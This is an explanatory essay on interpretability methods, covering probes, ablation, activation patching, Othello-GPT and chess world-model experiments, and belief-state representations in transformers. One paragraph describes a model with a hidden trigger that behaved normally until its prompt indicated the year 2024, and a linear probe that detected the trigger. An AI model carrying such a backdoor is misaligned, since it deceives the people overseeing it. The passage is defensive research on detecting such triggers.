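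In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from real language models but kept part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. A recognisable theme is therefore weak evidence that a direction is one of the network's own units.

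### When the probe reads something else

A probe trained to separate two groups will use whatever separates them. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a single-author preprint, discusses an example in which researchers wanted to know whether a model had seen certain texts during training. A probe on the model's activations distinguished seen from unseen texts with a score of 69.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the seen texts were Wikipedia passages about events before the model's training cutoff, and the unseen ones dated from afterwards. Earlier work had shown that a classifier could separate such sets without access to the model, because they differ in topic and style. The same kind of probe scored 54.0 and 51.9 when it had to separate seen from unseen items within a single dataset.

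Researchers can control for a suspected correlate by holding it constant or, where that is impossible, by measuring how well it does alone and subtracting its contribution. Braun tried a careful version of this subtraction and found that the estimated correction varied more than the chance fluctuations it was meant to be compared with. Including that uncertainty in the calculation raised the p-value of a seemingly significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

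Either remedy works only for correlates that someone has thought of. A probe for the latitude of cities might pick up words about snow and heat. A researcher who removed the weather words would still have to consider languages, crops and football leagues.

### Readable but unused

A network can also carry a property that it has no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Networks trained on this version still encoded information about tense.

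Training only on past-tense sentences barely changed how accurately a probe could recover tense from the simplest network tested. The probe was 82.2 per cent accurate, compared with 82.4 per cent after ordinary training and 50 per cent for guessing. Its test words were different from its training words, so memorising the vocabulary does not explain the result. The word vectors, which came from an earlier system, supplied much of the information. When the word vectors started out random instead, a probe on the same type of network was only 60.1 per cent accurate. These networks were older designs than transformers, but a transformer's residual stream also carries information forward by default.

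To find out whether a network uses a property, one can remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. If w is the direction a linear probe uses, the removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

new h = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

For h = (3, 2, 2) and w = (1, 0, −1), the weighted sum h · w is 1 and ‖w‖² is 2, so we subtract half of w from h. The result is (2.5, 2, 2.5), whose weighted sum under w is zero. One subtraction is usually not enough, because a second probe can often detect the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer.

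Each removal also damages the vector in other ways, so they compared it with removing the same number of random directions. They made these changes to BERT's final activations and measured how often BERT still produced the right word, which it did about 94 per cent of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest answer | Right word after removing the property | After removing random directions |
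|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probes found phrase boundaries about as easily as detailed parts of speech. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations ruined its predictions, while removing phrase-boundary information changed almost nothing. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would harm BERT's predictions.

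In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to produce. When the experimenters hid the word, as in BERT's original training, accuracy on the data with phrase labels was about 58 per cent, and it fell by 0.8 points when they removed information about where phrases start. So the result for phrase boundaries does not depend much on the easier setting. But it applies only to the end of the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and that the information then stays in the activations unused.

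A large effect from removing directions is not conclusive either, because those directions may contain other information. Elazar and colleagues tested this by giving the network the correct labels back and retraining the output step. With detailed parts of speech, accuracy returned to 92.7 per cent, so the labels made up for nearly all the damage. With grammatical dependencies, it recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so the removal had taken more than the dependencies. Where a removal has no effect, backup copies or other routes to the output may have preserved the behaviour, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks.

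### When a probe fails

A linear probe can fail on information that is present, so low probe accuracy does not show that a property is missing, as early studies often assumed. For example, if four points sit at the corners of a square and each pair of opposite corners has its own label, no straight line separates the two labels, even though a point's coordinates determine its label. A linear probe would fail for the same reason if a network stored two yes-or-no facts in separate directions and the probe tested whether exactly one of them was true.

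The researcher also has to choose the labels, which may not match the categories the network uses. In Othello-GPT, linear probes failed with one way of labelling the discs but succeeded with another. Belinkov considers having to choose properties in advance a basic limit of probing, because it favours properties that people already expect to matter and those with labelled data.

When a probe fails, researchers can try other labels or a more flexible probe, but each attempt is another chance to succeed by accident, and more flexible probes bring back the problem of memorising. Trying different labels with a linear probe is usually safer, because researchers can check the result with the same control tasks and random-network comparisons as before.

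### Transplanting an activation

Removal shows what happens when a network loses a property. Activation patching changes the property to a particular value by transplanting activations from another input. For grammatical number it could go like this:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the activation at one layer and one token position. Call it h_A.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" up to the same layer and position, where the activation is h_B.
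3. Replace h_B with h_A, or with a mixture of the two, and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Check whether the probability of "are" rises compared with "is", while other predictions stay as they were.

Replacing the whole vector transplants everything the first sentence left there. To test a single direction v, with length one, researchers change only the part of the vector that lies along it:

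new h = h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · v) v

If v comes from a probe for grammatical number and the model switches to "are", then the information the probe found is enough to change the verb. In a related 2018 experiment, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a number probe to adjust a language model's activations. Belinkov reports that this had little effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text but improved its predictions on sentences designed to test agreement.

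Yet a patch can work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose the activation at the end of the phrase has three numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in every ordinary sentence, although the later layers would respond to it strongly. The third is again 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and this is the one the network uses. Let the score for "are" over "is" be

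score = 2 × second number + third number

The plural phrase gives (1, 0, 1) and a score of 1, and the singular phrase gives (−1, 0, −1) and a score of −1. We then patch from plural to singular along the diagonal between the first two numbers, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the vectors is (2, 0, 2), and its part along v is (1, 1, 0). Adding that part to the singular vector gives (0, 1, −1), which has a score of 2 − 1 = 1, the same as the plural phrase.

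This result is perfect by the usual standard but misleading, because the direction combines a number that has no effect with a number that never varies. The patch uses the difference between singular and plural in the first number to change the second, which is normally dormant. An experimenter searching for the most effective direction could easily choose this one. It also passes a removal test, since removing the diagonal direction brings both scores to zero. Finding the mistake requires testing each number separately. Transplanting the first or second number alone leaves the score at −1, while transplanting the third changes it to 1.

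Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this kind of illusion in 2023. Barez and colleagues cite that work when they warn that a successful edit may work through unintended pathways or affect several properties at once. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that Makelov's definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered explanations that researchers would want to keep. Under either definition, the example shows that two directions can pass the same patching test even when the network normally uses only one. In a real transformer, many non-linear layers may follow the patch, so it is much harder to tell which parts of a direction affect their output.

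### Maps that fit any network

The interventions so far have used straight directions, but some networks may store properties along curves or in other non-linear ways. To allow for this, researchers could pass the activations through a flexible map, make the change there, and map the result back. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of a 2025 result by Denis Sutter and colleagues, a complex enough map can match an arbitrary network to the algorithm a researcher has in mind, even when the network's weights are random, so a match made with such a map doesn't by itself show that the network uses that algorithm.

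A lookup table shows how this can happen. Suppose the algorithm adds two numbers, stores the sum and then reports whether it is even, and that every input gives the network a different activation vector. A sufficiently flexible map can assign the right sum to each vector, however the vectors are arranged. To "change the sum to 7", the experimenter uses the map to replace the current vector with one that makes the later layers answer "odd". The intervention has the predicted effect even if the network does no addition, provided that the later layers can give both answers. As with the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, the experimenter's map does the computation.

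Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but the conclusion then depends on the hypothesis that networks store properties linearly, which has exceptions. Researchers who use a more flexible map can still test it on inputs not used to fit it, and can fit the same kind of map to a random network. If the map fitted to the random network does as well, the match is uninformative. Linear methods should also be compared with random baselines, because the partly random autoencoders did so well at editing.

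A probe can still be useful on its own. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a hidden trigger, which behaved normally until its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. A linear probe detected almost perfectly when the trigger was active. A warning system only has to recognise the dangerous state, so it can work even if the probe uses a different direction from the later layers. For claims about how a network works, Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing those by intervention. The table lists the conclusions that each kind of evidence supports.

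| Evidence | Supported conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe is accurate on new examples | This probe can predict the property from the activations | The probe may have learned the task, or may be reading the input or a correlate |
| It is also selective and clearly beats an untrained network and simple readouts of the input | Training probably made the property easier to read | A correlate may explain it, and the network may not use the property |
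| A probe fails | This probe did not work with these labels | The network may store the property in another form |
| Removing the property hurts more than removing random directions | The output depends on something in those directions | The removal may have taken other properties too |
| Removing it changes nothing | The output does not need those directions at that point | There may be another copy, or an earlier layer may have used it |
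| Patching one direction gives the specific output predicted | Changing that direction is enough to change the output | The effect may run through a normally dormant pathway |
| A flexible non-linear map matches the network to an algorithm | Very little, unless the match holds on new inputs and random networks fail the same test | The map may be doing the computation |

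## What did the board-game experiments find?

Researchers have run most of the tests in this table on one small network, Othello-GPT. Othello begins with two discs of each colour in the centre of the board, and Black moves first. Every move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs, and the game ends when neither player can move.

### Learning legal moves from transcripts

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of about 140,000 human championship games. On games held back from training, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the version trained on human games, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

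The network could not have stored every possible game, but it might have memorised a great deal. To check, the researchers trained a network only on games that did not open with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of the game tree. The network had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never seen, so memorised transcripts cannot explain its accuracy. Some boards in the test may still have been familiar, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

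### A board that only some probes could read

The next probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47 per cent of the time. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across all layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

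The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was unimpressed by this result, since a powerful enough probe could have worked out the board from the moves alone. The same kind of probe did poorly on the untrained network, which also carries some information about the moves, and this partly answers her objection. But the trained network might just represent the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use, without computing the board.

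Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network using different labels. Their linear probe classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to refute this finding but failed, and Mitchell came to regard it as impressive.

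### Why "mine" and "yours" work

Two moves are enough to show the difference. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where the letters stand for rows and the numbers for columns. Black plays E3, which traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White replies with D3, which turns D4 white. The discs on E4 and D5 keep their colours during White's reply, but their relative labels change:

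| Moves so far | Next to move | Square | Colour | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | White | E4 | black | yours |
| E3 | White | D5 | white | mine |
| E3, D3 | Black | E4 | black | mine |
| E3, D3 | Black | D5 | white | yours |

Suppose the network stores a number r for each square, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". It also stores a number p, which is 1 when Black is next to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe can read the relative label directly from r. The colour, with black as 1 and white as −1, is a product:

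colour = r × p

A linear probe for colour has to use a score of the form ar + bp + k that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For the two rows with a black disc, the scores are −a − b + k and a + b + k, which add up to 2k. For the two rows with a white disc, they are a − b + k and −a + b + k, which also add up to 2k. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of a, b and k works. (A real probe reads only one square, but over many games that square is black and white on both players' turns, so the probe faces the same four cases.)

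A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product and so do a small part of the computation itself, which would explain why the earlier non-linear probes succeeded.

The relative format also lets the network use one set of rules instead of two, because a move by either player is legal if it traps a run of "yours" between the new piece and a "mine". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to every other move, which separates the two players' moves.

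An accuracy of 99.6 per cent still has to be compared with what easy guesses would achieve. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input allows:

share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, one possible floor is the 61.8 per cent accuracy that Nanda and colleagues got by guessing the most likely content of each square at each point in the game. The ceiling is 100 per cent, because the moves determine the board. The relative probe recovers 99 per cent of the gap between the two, while a linear probe for black and white, which is 75.0 per cent accurate, recovers 35 per cent. This floor is lenient, since the moves also show directly which squares are occupied. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including the Othello work,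 against floors computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held, but the text itself largely explained others.

### Changing the board from inside

To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until their probe's output for one square changed. They started at the fourth layer and repeated the adjustment at every later one, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board.

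In the position after E3 and D3, Black can legally play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. If E4 were white instead of black, only C3 and C5 would be legal, because the other three moves need a black disc on E4 to trap a white disc. No legal game can produce this altered board, so the training games contain no examples of what follows it. If the network uses its internal board to predict moves, changing E4 to white on that board should make C3 and C5 its top predictions.

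When the altered board had N legal moves, the experimenters took the network's top N predictions. They counted each illegal move among them and each legal move missing from them as an error. In the example, a network that ignored the change and still ranked C2 and C4 highest would make four errors.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler edit, adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the residual stream:

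new activation = old activation + α × direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty"

| Change to one square | Errors without the edit | Errors after adjusting to the non-linear probe | Errors after adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, reachable boards (Li) | 2.68 | 0.12 | |
| Colour, unreachable boards (Li) | 2.59 | 0.06 | |
| Colour (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Disc removed (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

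These results are much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy after damaging the network would be, because the network switched to the particular moves that were legal on the altered board. The edits could in principle work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. That seems less likely here because the directions came from probes trained on ordinary games, not from a search for whatever changed the output most.

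Li and colleagues also used the edits to map which squares affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if that network was predicting good moves.

### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves in a single forward pass. It cannot update the board after every move, as a conventional program does, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

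Nanda and colleagues found some clues to how the network does this. They used a linear probe to identify, from the network's activations, which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc from those activations, the network predicted moves as if that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors, judged against the board with that disc unflipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

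They also found evidence that the network does not rely on the board alone. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder rules may be enough. But the network still used the board. When they edited its representation of the board in late positions, the average number of errors was 0.11, compared with 1.99 without the edit.

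In 2024 a group of student researchers looked at individual neurons and concluded that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell describes one of their examples, a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. These squares lie in a line, so the rule is right when the new disc on A4 traps discs on B4 and C4 against the player's own disc on D4, but wrong if D4 holds an opposing disc and the move was legal because of some other line. Other neurons follow different rules, some of which contradict this one, but together they nearly always produce the correct board.

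Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of analysis in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron in the feed-forward blocks, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 per cent).

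When the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of the trees that describe them, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons or fixed them at their average values, its accuracy fell sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees evidently captured most of what these neurons contribute.

A more precise experiment tested single patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose one arrangement of discs that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched it. The probability of the move fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 28.7 per cent of positions with that arrangement, compared with 9.4 per cent of positions where a different arrangement made the same move legal. The neurons therefore respond to specific patterns,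 but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so other parts of the network must also contribute to the prediction. Singh and colleagues also cite research on a mechanism that carries changes of ownership across moves and does not consist of local rules.

### Do many small rules amount to a world model?

If the students' conjecture is right, Mitchell thinks the heuristics count against calling what the model learned a world model in the sense that matters for human understanding. They resemble Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles upon circles. Rules about A4 and B4 are specific to one version of the game, whereas a person who understands trapping can immediately play on a ten-by-ten board.

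Othello-GPT does have a world model under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because a simple readout recovers the board and the network's output depends on it. The definition doesn't restrict how the network computes the board, and a network that must do so in eight layers may have to apply many rules at once.

A conventional Othello program also performs a long series of local checks, one square and one direction at a time, but we call it a single algorithm because a few lines of code generate all the checks. A short description might likewise generate all the local rules found in the network, in which case the network has learned something close to the general rule for trapping discs. The students favoured the other possibility, that each rule is a separate fact about a few squares and the network has not learned the general rule, but they did not prove it.

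Where a rule operates in the network also matters. Many of the neurons that Singh and colleagues found in later layers respond to conditions such as one square being empty, the next "theirs" and the next "mine". Such rules take the board as their input, so they use a model of the board. The rules that compute the board are an alternative only to the stronger claim that the network has learned the game's general principle.

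The evidence for a causal model of the board's state is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a compressed model of the rules. Testing Othello-GPT on a ten-by-ten board can't settle whether it has a compressed model of the rules, because its vocabulary has no tokens for the extra squares. A fairer test would be to remove one pattern in one corner from all the training games and see whether the network could still handle it. The network should succeed if it has learned a general rule, but not if it learns each pattern separately.

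The network represents the board throughout the game and also seems to use shortcuts near the end. This fits Beckmann and colleagues' view that a transformer may combine several complementary strategies.

### Other networks and chess

Later experiments tested whether these results held in other networks. Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dean Hazineh and co-authors, who found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. The representations were stronger in deeper networks.

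In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. A program that kept track of the board correctly would predict the second move as accurately as the first.

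They criticise the earlier studies for relying on probes, which can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how the information about different squares fits together. They instead looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the similarity between models ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

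That conclusion seems too strong. Two models could have similar activations because both track the number of moves played or the squares already taken, and the method includes no intervention to test whether either model uses a representation of the board. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games. On the random games, they predicted illegal moves between 27 and 38 per cent of the time, so their similarity did not reflect an accurate grasp of the rules.

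Human chess games, unlike random Othello games, involve players of different abilities. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a network can predict human games better by estimating how good the players are. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a language model on transcripts of real chess games and found that it represented both the board and the players' skill. The moves don't directly specify a player's skill, as they do a disc's position in Othello, so the model has to infer it from the quality of play. Intervening on these representations changed how the model played.

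None of these experiments shows a network working out what will happen several moves later. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of this in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine whose network is a transformer. Leela represents its own best future moves internally, and in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. This is closer to the kind of model Mitchell and LeCun have in mind, one that can be run. But Leela receives the board as input, with one token per square, so it doesn't have to discover from a transcript that there is a board.

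### From games to language

Othello-GPT disproves the claim that training on next-token prediction can never produce a causal model of the situation that the sequences describe. It doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text has such a model of the world, because Othello makes one unusually easy to learn. The moves determine the board completely, and every transcript is accurate. The board also determines which moves are legal, so the training task rewards tracking it at every step. A newspaper article, by contrast, leaves out most of the situation it describes, and a model can predict many of its words without knowing what was left out.

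The original experiment already gives some reason for caution. The board was much harder to read from the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games than from the one trained on random games, with a lowest probe error of 9.4 per cent instead of 1.7. The version trained on human games also made illegal predictions about 500 times as often. Human games are closer to ordinary text than random ones, since people played them for reasons that the transcript doesn't state. That may explain the worse results, but there were also far fewer human games, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

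In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models pretrained on text often did worse at the game than models trained from scratch, though Mistral was sometimes an exception. With 200,000 random games, Flan-T5's error rate was 45.0 per cent with language pretraining and 21.2 per cent without it. Mitchell concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models was still lacking, though there was some for networks trained on narrow domains.

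Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, tested general language models on Othello without training them on it. The models predicted legal moves more often when the prompt contained more example games. The researchers caution that shortcuts such as eliminating candidates may account for part of this improvement. A model could improve a good deal just by avoiding occupied squares, because a random empty square is a legal move 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a random square anywhere on the board. The researchers did find internal representations that affected the models' answers, but in a different task, inferring the layout of a grid of fruit names.

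## Does predicting well require a world model?

Othello-GPT shows that next-token training can produce a model of the situation behind a sequence. Several theorists have tried to prove the stronger claim that any system that predicts or acts well enough must have such a model. Their theorems use different assumptions and different definitions of a model, and some prove less than people cite them for.

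### Perfect and nearly perfect prediction

In the simplest case, the world is a finite automaton. In Othello, a state is a board position plus whose turn it is, the tokens are moves, and the rules determine which state each move leads to. An illegal move leads to a "reject" state that no later move can leave.

Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers a world, described as an automaton, when it allows exactly the valid continuations of every valid sequence. They prove that this happens if and only if, after every valid sequence, the model gives some probability to each valid next token and none to the rest. A model that allows exactly the valid continuations must meet this condition, because a single token is a continuation of length one. A model that meets the condition also gets longer continuations right. For example, a continuation of three tokens is valid exactly when each token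 is valid at its position, and the model can generate it exactly when each token has some probability at its position. If validity and nonzero probability agree for every single token, they also agree for all three together.

The proof requires exact predictions after every valid sequence, and a model that is almost always right may still be far from recovering the world. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 after every sequence of moves has no information about the board. But if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the number of discs in a column can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent. In all of these states, every move the model might make is legal.

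Now suppose two boards are identical except that the first column holds three discs on one and five on the other. The same next moves are legal on both. The legal moves differ only after players have dropped another 995 discs into the first column of each board, when the next disc fits on one but not on the other.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, shows that the smallest automaton for a language has one state for each group of equivalent sequences, where two sequences are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. So for any two of its states, at least one continuation, possibly a very long one, is valid from one state but not the other. This also defines a state by what can come next, without mentioning discs or squares.

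Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. For any two states, they call the continuations valid from both the *interior*. The *boundary* contains the continuations that are valid from the first state but fail from the second only at their last token. In the example, playing 996 more discs in the first column is on the boundary between the board with three discs there and the board with five.

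The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The experimenters sample 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence. The model fails the test if any token in them has a probability of 1 per cent or less after the second sequence.

The *distinction* test uses sequences that lead to different states, and compares the model's boundary with the true one:

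recall = share of the true boundary that the model allows after the first sequence but not after the second

precision = share of the model's boundary that is really valid from the first state but not from the second

The model that ignores the Connect-4 board treats all sequences alike, so it passes every compression test but has zero recall on the distinction test. Vafa and colleagues' taxi-route models nearly always predicted legal turns, but they failed the compression test for at least half of the states. Both tests work only if the experimenters know all the rules of the world and each token leads to exactly one next state.

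### Tracking a hidden state

Text rarely determines the situation it describes, so a reader has to deal in probabilities. The standard simple case is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state, together called its belief state, and updates them by Bayes's rule after each token x:

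new belief = (old belief × T⁽ˣ⁾) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T⁽ˣ⁾)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of probabilities. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

Suppose a diarist is either cheerful or gloomy and writes one word a day. On cheerful days the word is "good" with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise "bad", and on gloomy days it is the other way round. Each night the diarist's mood changes with a probability of 10 per cent. The table for "good" is then:

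| | To cheerful | To gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| From cheerful | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| From gloomy | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

A reader who starts with even odds and sees "good" computes 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.37 for cheerful and 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.13 for gloomy. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.74 and 0.26, the reader's belief about the next day's mood. Two more entries change it as follows:

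| Entries so far | Belief that the diarist is now cheerful | Probability that the next word is "good" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| good | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| good, good | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| good, good, bad | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The order of the words matters. "Bad, good, good" has the same words as the last row, but the probability that "good" comes next is 0.66, so a reader who only counted words would predict less well.

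In this example, anyone who knows the probability of the next word can work out the belief, but in other processes different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random 0 or 1. Someone who knows this pattern but starts reading at an arbitrary point can tell after "01" that the random digit is next. After "10", the next digit could be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit is therefore 0 half the time after either "01" or "10". But the digit after that is always 0 in the case of "01", and 0 only a quarter of the time in the case of "10". A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as the same would predict the next token just as well but the one after it less well.

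A recurrent network carries only a summary from one token to the next, and whatever the summary omits is lost. To predict as well as possible, it must therefore keep everything relevant to the future. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so in principle it could discard a distinction and reconstruct it later. Shai and colleagues accept that this requirement is much less obvious for transformers, and they treat it as a hypothesis to test.

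They first trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final residual stream reproduced this fractal, including on inputs not used to fit the map. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

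Their second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between these states in the network's activations closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but not the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The researchers could read the whole belief state only from all the layers together.

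Good prediction does not require this linear format. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Their finding of a linear representation is therefore about what training tends to produce. They also didn't test whether the network used this representation to update its beliefs.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how small transformers trained on Mess3 compute their beliefs. Bayes's rule works through the tokens one at a time, but attention processes them in parallel. In these networks, each token separately corrects the starting belief, and more distant tokens make smaller corrections. In the diary, the latest word would move the belief that the diarist is cheerful by 0.24,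 the one before by 0.19 and the one before that by 0.15. For "good, good, bad", adding these corrections to the starting belief gives 0.61, not far from the correct 0.55. For three "good" entries it gives 1.09, which is too large to be a probability; the correct value is 0.86. The networks' activations after attention likewise formed a fractal that differed from the correct one, and the feed-forward block then reshaped it into nearly the right form.

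These networks were trained only on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary open language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models had to infer each process from the prompt alone. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99, while controls with shuffled or random beliefs scored very low. Patching and steering the activations along the directions the probes found left the predictions about as accurate as before, but writing in an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse.

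This is good evidence that the models represent and use something close to a belief state, but some caution is needed because the researchers chose processes that the models predicted well. Also, the typical accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, the model they describe in most detail, was no better than that of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, so a heuristic about recent letters could have done equally well. However, Balcells and colleagues found that a readout from the middle layers usually predicted better than the model's own output, which suggests that the activations contain more information about the process than the output reflects.

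### What a competent agent has to know

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends belief states to agents, which must account for their own actions as well as what they perceive. Claims that agents need models are much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good-regulator theorem, usually quoted as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

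*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) sets out the formal statement, which is narrower. Among regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a simplified copy that preserves some of its structure. The original version assumes that everything is deterministic and the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. In their paper on defining world models, Li and colleagues call the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

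The theorem's conclusion is also weak. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that it shows only that the regulator has a fixed action for each state, which Conant and Ashby then interpret as a model. The action could be the same for every state. If a closed valve keeps a tank at the right level in any weather, the simplest optimal regulator never opens the valve, and it would count as a model of the weather while containing no information about it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports similar complaints that the definitions are loose and that the proof doesn't clearly establish the famous claim.

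*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a modern version of the theorem for agents that perceive only part of their environment. Whenever such an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates based on what it senses. But the observer may choose a different interpretation with a simpler model, and the model need not match the real environment.

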